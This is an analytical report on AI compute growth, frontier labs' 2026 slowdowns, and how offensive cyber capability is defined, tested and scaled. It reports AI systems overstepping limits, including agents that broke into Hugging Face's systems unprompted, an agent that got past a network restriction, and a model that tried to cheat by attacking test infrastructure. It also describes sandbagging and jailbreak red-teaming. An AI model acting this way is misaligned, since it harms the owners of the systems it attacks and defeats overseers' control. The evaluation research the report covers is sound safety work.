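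| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 14-fold |
| All compute | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8-fold |
| Compute for serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3-fold |
| Compute for research, training and internal use | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9-fold |

Spending on research compute grew about as fast as Epoch AI's trend for training runs. The match may be a coincidence, because the spending covers thousands of experiments as well as the main runs, and the amount of computing a dollar buys changes from year to year. Still, the spending shows no sign of a slowdown. Anthropic spent about two-thirds of its compute budget on developing and using its own models, and little more than a quarter on serving customers.

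Newer models are not always trained with more compute. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a very large pre-trained model released about six months earlier. By 2025, OpenAI had found that it could gain more per unit of compute from reinforcement learning (RL) than from pre-training, and a smaller model could make the many attempts that RL requires faster and with less compute. OpenAI was also short of time and chips. Epoch AI expected the reduction to be temporary, because the compute used for RL was growing quickly and would soon raise total training compute again.

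GPT-5 was the better model on most tests despite using less training compute, which weakens any simple rule that the model with the most training compute is the best. OpenAI's total demand for compute still grew. Experiments took some of it, and a model that reasons at length before answering shifts some compute from training to use. Outsiders who tracked only training compute would have seen a decline and missed this growth.

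The trend is even harder to check for the newest models, because the leading laboratories no longer disclose how much compute they use to train their closed models. There appears to be no public estimate for GPT-6 Astra or its 2026 competitors, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol came from compute. The fivefold trend is based on earlier models and on models whose makers disclose more.

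### Chips, power, data and money

In August 2024, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times their estimate for GPT-4, an increase that would take just under six years at fivefold annual growth. They expected electricity and chip production to limit training runs before data did.

Chips are already scarce. Anthropic says it is short of compute, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company buys short-term capacity at a higher price when demand exceeds what it has booked. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discusses podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that compute may become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years as AI companies bid against each other for it. Budgets could then keep rising steeply while the compute they buy rises much less, and the spending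 figures above would overstate the growth in compute.

Limited electricity supply is more likely to delay the growth of compute than to end it. A large data centre needs a connection to the grid and often new power lines and generators, all of which take years to build. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between American states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades that its data centres need and to reduce their demand at peak times. Companies can also build generators on site or split a training run between several locations. These measures cost little compared with the chips.

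The supply of text sets a softer limit. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much text is enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which takes about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than a thousand times the estimate for GPT-4. To go further, developers have to repeat text or generate it, with diminishing returns. RL depends less on published text, because the model learns from its own attempts.

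A lack of money could stop compute growth sooner than any other limit if investors lost confidence. Tom's Hardware adds up Anthropic's disclosed contracts for computing capacity to roughly $800 billion between 2026 and 2036. The five largest would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver all the capacity, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, up 45% from the quarter before. He considers that growth disappointing for Anthropic, but two more quarters at the same pace would bring annualized revenue above $103 billion. The company also held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. OpenAI, its largest competitor, is in a weaker position. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* contrasts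 Anthropic's small operating profit in the second quarter with OpenAI's deepening losses.

The $800 billion total includes both commitments that Anthropic can cancel and ones it can't. Anthropic can end its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, at 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the machines. IBTimes UK cites an earlier Reuters count, made on a different basis, of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or would owe regardless of use. If demand fell, Anthropic would therefore be in financial trouble well before its supply of chips shrank, and it would have a strong incentive to use idle chips for training. A crash would probably take a year or more to slow compute growth.

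### The argument that returns will fall

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that more compute improves models but argues that the improvement is becoming too expensive to continue at the recent pace. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he studied charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to reason at length. Raising the model's score on a difficult mathematics exam from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much inference compute or roughly 10,000 times as much RL training compute. By this measure, RL training compute has to grow by the square of the factor needed for inference compute to achieve the same gain.

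Scaling up RL at first added little to the total compute of a training run because RL used so little of it. If RL takes 1 unit of compute and pre-training takes 100, multiplying RL by ten raises the total from 101 to 110, an increase of 9%. Once RL and pre-training use equal amounts, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Laboratories could therefore make several tenfold increases early on, but Ord argues that they can no longer do so with so little additional compute.

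A laboratory pays for pre-training once and can spread the cost over every user, but if a model does better by reasoning ten times as long, someone has to pay for the extra inference on every task. Ord finds that much of the gain from RL comes from enabling models to use longer reasoning, so that part of the gain carries this recurring cost too. He expects progress to slow as laboratories reach the limit of what they can afford to spend on both RL and inference.

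His slopes come from one early model and one exam, and they hold the method fixed. Better methods have so far cut costs fast. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, for the two models OpenAI released in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's general index at $4.00 a task. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, level with September's GPT-6 Astra, and cost $1.01 a task against $6.24. After eleven weeks, customers could buy the same general ability for about a sixth of the cost. These costs depend on prices that OpenAI sets, so part of the saving could be a thinner profit margin. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also claims a higher score than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

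Ord's argument is about the cost of reaching the next level, so cheaper results at a fixed level do not refute it. But they do weaken the prediction of a slowdown, because a laboratory that cuts the cost of an attempt by two-thirds can afford three times as many attempts on the same budget, in RL as well as in use. The dispute is over whether methods will keep improving as quickly as the returns to compute decline, which neither Ord's figures nor eleven weeks of price cuts can settle.

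Other critics doubt that buying more compute will achieve what its supporters claim. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that systems based on language models will never rival human intelligence and has compared their intelligence to a cat's, according to To Vima. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own laboratory, said in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research. He did not believe that scaling the current approach a hundredfold would transform everything. He argued that models generalise far worse than people and that solving this problem requires a new idea.

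Sutskever still expects to need large computers to try out new ideas, so he disputes how laboratories should use their compute more than whether they should have it. LeCun's claim is broader, but it is about human intelligence as a whole. A system could fall well short of that and still become very good at breaking into computers, where a program can often check whether an attack has succeeded. Someone who agrees with LeCun has reason to expect that investors will one day be disappointed, which would slow the growth of compute, but has much less reason to expect models to stop getting better at hacking before then.

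### The restraint of 2026

Until 2026, the limits discussed were mostly financial. That summer, some laboratories began to hold back work they could afford. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it tightened network controls and monitoring. In August, when it could no longer rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, it also suspended any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. It kept larger reinforcement learning runs for later versions on hold for longer, and restarted the most important of them on 28 August.

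In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei argued for slowing AI progress without halting training. He gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first of these.

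Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In a statement mentioned in Clark's newsletter, about 1,337 employees of Western laboratories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, Romero recounts, and China called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook".

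Later in September, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past a network restriction. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal. The interruption to releases was short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying customers on 17 November. It rated this model Critical for cyber capability as well, and it was the company's first public model to reach High for the ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for the release.

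Anthropic went a little further at the end of November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if its safety work was not ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

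Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. It accepts that Anthropic did move something, because the company had already disclosed in its October prospectus that it was postponing a pre-training run by more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to become extremely dangerous, in which case the waiting periods would add 84 days.

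The delays are also small compared with the growth in compute. When training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about 6% in two weeks and about 20% in six, and a laboratory can make up for either delay by using more chips in the next run. Despite this restraint, Anthropic kept buying computing capacity. Between the end of June and its October filing, it signed about $245 billion of new minimum commitments, by Tom's Hardware's count. Amodei's proposed law would not restrict such purchases. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he opposes a cap on compute and prefers to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He has not yet proposed values for the thresholds.

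## What counts as offensive cyber capability, and how it is tested

Capability thresholds like the ones Amodei wants in law are useful only if people agree on what they measure. People often disagree about what a hacking threshold measures, because "hacking" covers several abilities and a model can have some without the others.

### Abilities that are easy to confuse

Knowledge of hacking is the easiest ability to test. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects, includes 1,987 on cyber security, according to *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024). That paper introduces a hands-on test instead. A model can answer multiple-choice questions well and still fail when it has to run commands on a computer and respond to the results.

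Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A model that correctly explains a published flaw demonstrates knowledge, but it gives almost no uplift to someone who could have found the same explanation with a search engine.

Autonomy means completing the work without a person's help. Suppose a model can do all but one of the 32 steps in AISI's range "The Last Ones". It cannot complete the attack by itself, but if the whole attack would take an expert 20 hours and the remaining step takes her one, she can attack 20 networks in the time she used to need for one. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, criticises an "autonomy-first bias" in early tests for this reason, since a model that speeds up the hardest steps already makes attacks cheaper. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises companies to look for the bottlenecks where AI would help an attacker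 most. Autonomy still matters for large-scale hacking, because if each target takes an hour of expert time, the number of available experts limits how many targets can be attacked.

Finding a flaw is different from exploiting it. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in both, to a small group of vetted customers. According to Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos*, an automated system built around the model flagged 2,308 possible flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The system reproduced 1,724 of them in tests and wrote working exploits for 948, or 41% of those flagged. Some flaws can't be exploited by anyone, so that percentage depends on more than the model's skill.

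A weaker model might find 2,000 flaws and exploit none of them. It would still be useful to defenders, who can fix a flaw without exploiting it, and to an attacker who employs someone to write exploits. A model can also be better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found only 40.3% of the flaws in one test without access to source code, but completed 95% of the tasks in another test that covered exploits against business software. The tests used different tasks, so the gap between the scores is only a rough guide to the difference between the two abilities.

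A working exploit is also much less than control of a network. The Linux exploits work only for someone who already has limited access to the machine, while an attacker with a stolen password may be able to take over a badly configured network without any exploit. A model could therefore do well at intrusion despite writing exploits poorly, or write excellent exploits but fail to get beyond the first computer it breaks into.

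A model might take over a network while setting off alarms. The attack would succeed if nobody checked them, but a security team that responded within minutes might stop it after a few steps. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored far lower on evasion than on network attacks.

The ability to attack many targets depends on cost as well as skill. If a model breaks into one network in a hundred and each attempt costs $10, a criminal can try 100,000 networks for $1 million and break into about a thousand. An evaluator who counts only the success rate would see that model as weak. Irregular argues that many organisations rely on "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees, for example, may be badly defended but escape expert attackers because they have more valuable targets. A cheap model of modest skill could remove that protection, while a model that needs days and a large budget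 to defeat one well-defended network might not.

### The laboratories' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. Both relate to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

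A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With tools but no human help, it can find flaws and write working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry out the attack from start to finish.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

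In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High. Irregular notes that OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and on 1 September it named Astra the first Critical model. In November it also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, up from High for the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

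The seven months between February and September are a poor measure of how fast models moved between levels, because OpenAI applied different standards of evidence. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but it named Astra Critical after gathering positive evidence. The announcement of 7 August, six months after the February decision, is closer to that decision in kind.

OpenAI's published evidence for Astra mainly concerns the condition about exploits. In expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The browser attack got past the browser's internal barriers and ran commands on the computer itself. OpenAI published less about whether Astra could plan and complete a whole attack from a broad goal. One browser and one operating system may also not count as the "many" systems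 the definition requires, though OpenAI based its decision on a wider set of tests.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, a model reaches the cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1", if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". The definition mentions neither autonomy nor hardened targets. Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the threshold even if a competitor's model already offers the same help. Google considers competitors' models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. In April 2026, it added lower "tracked" levels for some other dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, but not for cyber attacks.

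Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for hacking. The version that took effect in February 2026 covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. None of the changes Anthropic (2026) listed up to version 3.3, in May, added a cyber threshold. The February text doesn't support Irregular's description of the policy as having thresholds comparable to OpenAI's. Anthropic does restrict models because of their hacking ability, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't check such a decision against a rule or tell how Mythos would compare with a model that OpenAI rates Critical.

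A model can also meet one company's definition but not the other's. Suppose a model can't defeat a hardened system or finish an attack alone, but helps thousands of petty criminals extort money from small businesses. It would meet neither of OpenAI's conditions for Critical, but it might reach Google's threshold if the criminals did enough damage in total. Because the two companies use "Critical" differently, a model's rating at one is a poor guide to its rating at the other.

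### How much depends on "hardened"

OpenAI uses "reasonably hardened" for High and "hardened" for Critical, but neither definition explains what makes a target hardened. Administrators usually harden a system by installing updates, removing unneeded services and limiting what each account may do. Developers harden a browser by building barriers inside it, so that a flaw in one part does not expose the whole computer.

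OpenAI's plainer explanations make the two levels harder to tell apart. In December 2025, it described High partly as the ability to write remote zero-day exploits that work against "well-defended systems", according to TechInformed. In September 2026, it described Critical as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many "well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. By these descriptions, the levels differ in how many systems a model can attack and how much human help it needs, but hardly at all in how well defended each system is.

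A hardened program is also different from a hardened organisation. A hospital might install every update promptly but employ nobody to watch for intruders. Its software would be hardened, but the hospital as a whole arguably would not. If a model devised a new way into the hospital's network and took it over unaided, one evaluator could rate the model's capability Critical and another only High. Astra's successes against a browser and an operating system are strong evidence of what it can do against hardened software, but weaker evidence of what it can do against companies that also have monitoring and security staff.

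The word "hardened" also matters at the lower level, High, which a model can reach by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) concludes from tests on the range "The Last Ones" that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to them. Such systems are probably not "reasonably hardened", so a model could finish the range without showing that it meets this criterion for High.

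OpenAI may clarify its definitions, since it was rewriting its framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September, however, it still judged Astra by the existing definitions.

### The tests and what they leave out

The main tests differ in what they give the model and what they count as success.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success |
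|---|---|---|
| AISI's CTF suite | Small target systems at four levels of difficulty | Recovering a hidden string |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from four hacking competitions | Recovering a hidden string |
| CyberGym | The code of a real program and a description of a known flaw | Producing an input that triggers the flaw |
| ExploitBench | Known flaws in real software | Writing a working exploit |
| The Last Ones | Access to a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sub-networks | Completing 32 steps, ending in full control |
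| Cooling Tower | Access to a simulated industrial site | Completing seven steps, ending in an attack on the control system |

AISI's CTF suite has four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI gives models up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt at the lower two levels and up to 50 million at the upper two, then averages the results of several attempts. Because a larger token budget can raise a score, the drop in success from apprentice to practitioner tasks would probably be steeper if AISI used the same budget for all levels.

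CTF tasks test skills separately, so they can't show whether a model can combine dozens of steps across a network. Each task is also guaranteed to have a solution, so it always makes sense to keep looking, whereas a real attacker has to decide when to give up on a system that may have no usable flaw.

Public benchmarks make it easier for outsiders to compare models, but their tasks and solutions can end up in training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI was worried about such contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version. It also found two zero-days and used them in its attack, so the test measured the discovery of new flaws as well as the exploitation of known ones.

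*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* addresses contamination by using new tasks and keeping four of the 15 private. It bases the tasks on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, to cover the stages of an intrusion, including moving between machines and evading detection. But the catalogue lists 637 techniques and sub-techniques, so 15 tasks are a small sample. Small changes to the instructions or the test environment also altered the results considerably, so a failure may reflect how an evaluator set up the task.

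AISI's ranges come closer to testing a whole intrusion. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish one range, "The Last Ones", and it counts completed steps as well as full successes. But the range has no defenders or penalties for triggering alerts, so it is nearly useless for measuring evasion. It is also much smaller than a large company's network, and its designers ensured that a route to full control exists. AISI has since built harder ranges with defences, including the one Astra solved.

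Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, but a model has to get through ordinary computers first. Mythos Preview got stuck at that earlier stage, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

None of these tests directly measures attacks on many targets, but an evaluator can estimate how many tokens each success takes. Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, so one full takeover took at most about 330 million tokens on average. The estimate applies only to networks like the simulated one, and an attacker would also have to find suitable targets and gain access to them.

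### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. In the 3CB experiments, OpenAI's o1 models solved few of the tasks because of aggressive safety filtering, and their low scores alone could have been mistaken for a lack of ability.

Safeguards can also fail. When OpenAI tried to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests and Astra refused 91.5%. Separate filters and monitoring might still have stopped the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse. Anyone who stole a model's parameters could remove its safeguards. A laboratory needs to know what a model can do without safeguards before it can decide how strong they have to be.

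Testing this way is risky. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running with reduced safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks", according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A model's tendency to attack systems is separate from its ability to do so, and OpenAI later tested the tendency by giving models very hard exploit tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests, while Astra, the better hacker, did not try in any.

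Even without safeguards, a test may not show everything a model can do. For example, the model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators who can't overcome sandbagging should replace the measured score with a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

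## Whether more compute makes a model better at hacking

A test score measures how well a finished model hacks but shows little about where the skill came from. The argument that laboratory spending leads to large-scale hacking depends on much of that skill coming from compute. Compute can contribute during training, during each attempt the finished model makes, and when the model or its scaffold is adapted for hacking, which takes comparatively little compute. Evaluators know a good deal about the effect of inference compute because they set the token budget themselves, but much less about the effect of training compute, which matters most to the argument.

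### Hacking as a by-product

AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic has made the same claim about Claude Mythos Preview. If they are right, a laboratory that only wants to make its model better at programming will also make it better at hacking.

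Mythos Preview is the main example. Anthropic reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over its previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the score on CyberGym, which tests models on known flaws in real programs, rose from 66.6% to 83.1%, so the newer model failed about half as often. The AI Security Institute found continued improvement on capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. This roughly fits the by-product claim, because long attacks rely heavily on general skills such as planning and recovering from mistakes.

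OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 had scored 52.4%. AISI took the result as a sign that Mythos Preview was not a one-off. But the two models could have reached similar scores because both companies had trained them on security exercises, and only the companies know how many they used. A company that gave its model a great deal of practice at finding and fixing bugs can still truthfully say that it did not train the model to hack.

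The cause is just as uncertain in other measurements. On the hardest private tasks in Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular credits better reasoning, better-chosen training data, and changes to the scaffolds and tools. The effects of these three causes can't be separated, because each score is an average across the best models of its period, which often ran in different scaffolds. Only better reasoning clearly fits the by-product claim, and the better-chosen data may well have included security material.

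A stricter test would ask whether a model's general ability predicts its hacking score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, is one measure of general ability. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single number per model. A plain average would mislead, because developers test their models on different benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. Epoch AI instead fits a curve of this form to all the results at once:

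score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how steeply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With s = 1, a model one unit above should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%. Because the same C has to fit all of a model's results, Epoch AI can compare two models that have few tests in common, as long as other models connect them through shared tests. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index.

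A researcher could plot models' hacking scores against an index of general ability. If most models fell near one line, general ability would predict hacking scores well, and a model far above the line would probably have had extra training in hacking or a better scaffold. The index would have to exclude security benchmarks, or the comparison would be partly circular. Comparing models released at about the same time would also help, because nearly every score has risen since 2023.

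Even a perfect fit would not show that more compute caused the gains in ability, because an index rises with any improvement, whatever its cause. GPT-5, for example, was better than GPT-4.5 on most tests, although OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute.

### Comparing models of different sizes

The cleanest experiment would be to train several models that differ only in compute and test how well each one hacks. No leading laboratory appears to have published such a comparison for its frontier models. Since the laboratories also keep their training compute secret, outsiders cannot say how much a tenfold increase in compute raises a current model's hacking score.

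Small open-weight models offer some direct evidence. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 323 CTF tasks from competitions for school pupils, university students and professionals. Each model had one attempt per task and at most 40 turns. The researchers then gave the same models practice at hacking and retested them. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of tasks solved.

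| Model | School (91) | University (192) | Professional (40) | All (323) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 38 | 3 | 2 | 43 |
| 14 billion | 55 | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| 32 billion | 60 | 9 | 2 | 71 |
| 8 billion, after practice | 59 | 12 | 4 | 75 |
| 14 billion, after practice | 67 | 19 | 8 | 94 |
| 32 billion, after practice | 75 | 26 | 7 | 108 |

If the three models were trained on the same amount of text, the largest took four times the training compute of the smallest. Before practice, it solved 28 more tasks than the smallest, 22 of them at school level. It did no better on the professional tasks, but there were too few successes for that comparison to mean much. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that performance "scales predictably with model size". The totals rise with size in all the families they tested, but two or three sizes per family are too few to establish a formula, and all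 of these models are far weaker than the frontier models of 2026.

Their other results are some evidence against the by-product claim. The 32-billion-parameter model from the previous generation, Qwen2.5, solved 75 tasks, slightly more than the newer model of the same size. A generation of general progress therefore brought no visible gain in hacking at the largest size, though the newer models did better at the two smaller sizes.

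Zhuo and colleagues also tested SWE-agent-LM, two models that other researchers had trained to fix software bugs. The larger, with 32 billion parameters, solved only 41 tasks, and the smaller solved none. Zhuo and colleagues infer that skill at debugging does not transfer to hacking. If that held for frontier models, it would contradict AISI.

The inference goes further than the results allow. When the researchers read the smaller model's attempts, they found that it had failed for the more basic reason that it could not follow the instructions, apparently because it had adapted too closely to software repair. Frontier laboratories train on many kinds of task, which makes that failure less likely. SWE-agent-LM is good evidence that narrow practice at coding can make a model worse at hacking, but weak evidence about a model that has improved at coding, planning and following unfamiliar instructions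 together.

### Practice at hacking

Practice helped much more clearly. Training data for hacking is scarce because organisers usually take a competition's target systems offline once it ends, and only the contestants' written accounts of their solutions remain. Zhuo and colleagues collected 6,188 of these accounts, excluding competitions that appeared in their tests. They used one copy of DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, to play a contestant and another to imitate the computer under attack, so they needed no working target. This second copy had the written solution and could give a hint when the contestant got stuck. The researchers kept the sessions that ended with the right hidden string and trained the smaller models on 9,464 of them.

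After this practice, the smallest Qwen3 model solved more tasks than the largest had solved without it, so practice helped at least as much as a fourfold increase in size. Size still mattered, since the largest model solved 33 more tasks than the smallest after both had practised. The largest model's success rate of 33.4% came fairly close to the 37.2% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model of 2024.

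The variety of practice tasks also mattered. Practicing on all the available tasks raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on the school tasks from 60.4% to 73.6%, but after practicing on only a tenth of them, it scored slightly lower than it had with no practice.

A frontier laboratory can do the same with far more compute and with real test systems. OpenAI specialised a model, GPT-6 Cyber, in finding and exploiting flaws. When a general-purpose model's hacking score jumps, an outsider cannot tell how much of the jump came from a larger training run and how much from the choice of exercises in it. Training on hacking exercises takes compute, but a laboratory could free up that compute by training less on other subjects, without increasing the total.

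### More compute per attempt

The evidence on inference compute is much stronger, because an evaluator can run the same model with different budgets. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private test suites on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular 1,000 turns. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's scaffold used a compaction tool to condense the earlier part of an attempt and let the model continue.

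Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. In earlier tests, a larger budget mostly led to longer failed attempts, because models often lost track of what they had done or repeated their mistakes.

In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Reaching 50% at the same rate would take almost four more doublings, to about 650 million tokens.

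Those numbers grow fast, but from a low base. The average AISI run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Even at the most expensive run's rate, an attempt with 650 million tokens would cost less than $800. An evaluator who has to repeat hundreds of tasks several times may be unable to afford that much per attempt, but an attacker with one valuable target could easily pay it.

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mainly to attempts that have already gone wrong. A rational attacker would choose a budget near the one with the lowest cost per success, which may be well below the budget that gives the model its highest success rate.

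AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small to give precise success rates and that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a larger AISI comparison from June 2026, covered 12 models on seven benchmarks. For hacking, it reused AISI's results from ten models on 71 CTF tasks, with up to 50 million tokens, and from five models on the simulated network "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million. Each model had five attempts per task.

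All ten models were still improving on the CTF tasks when they reached the token limit. On "The Last Ones", three of the five models were still improving at the limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stopped, probably because it lacked the ability to get any further. The newest, a later version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI first tested, had also stopped, but it had already completed most of the steps and had little left to gain.

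The threshold for "still improving" was low, however. McFadyen and colleagues applied the term to any model that gained at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. Each model made 355 attempts at the CTF tasks, so two more successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens were enough to qualify. The finding rules out a complete halt in all ten models, but their gains could still have been very small.

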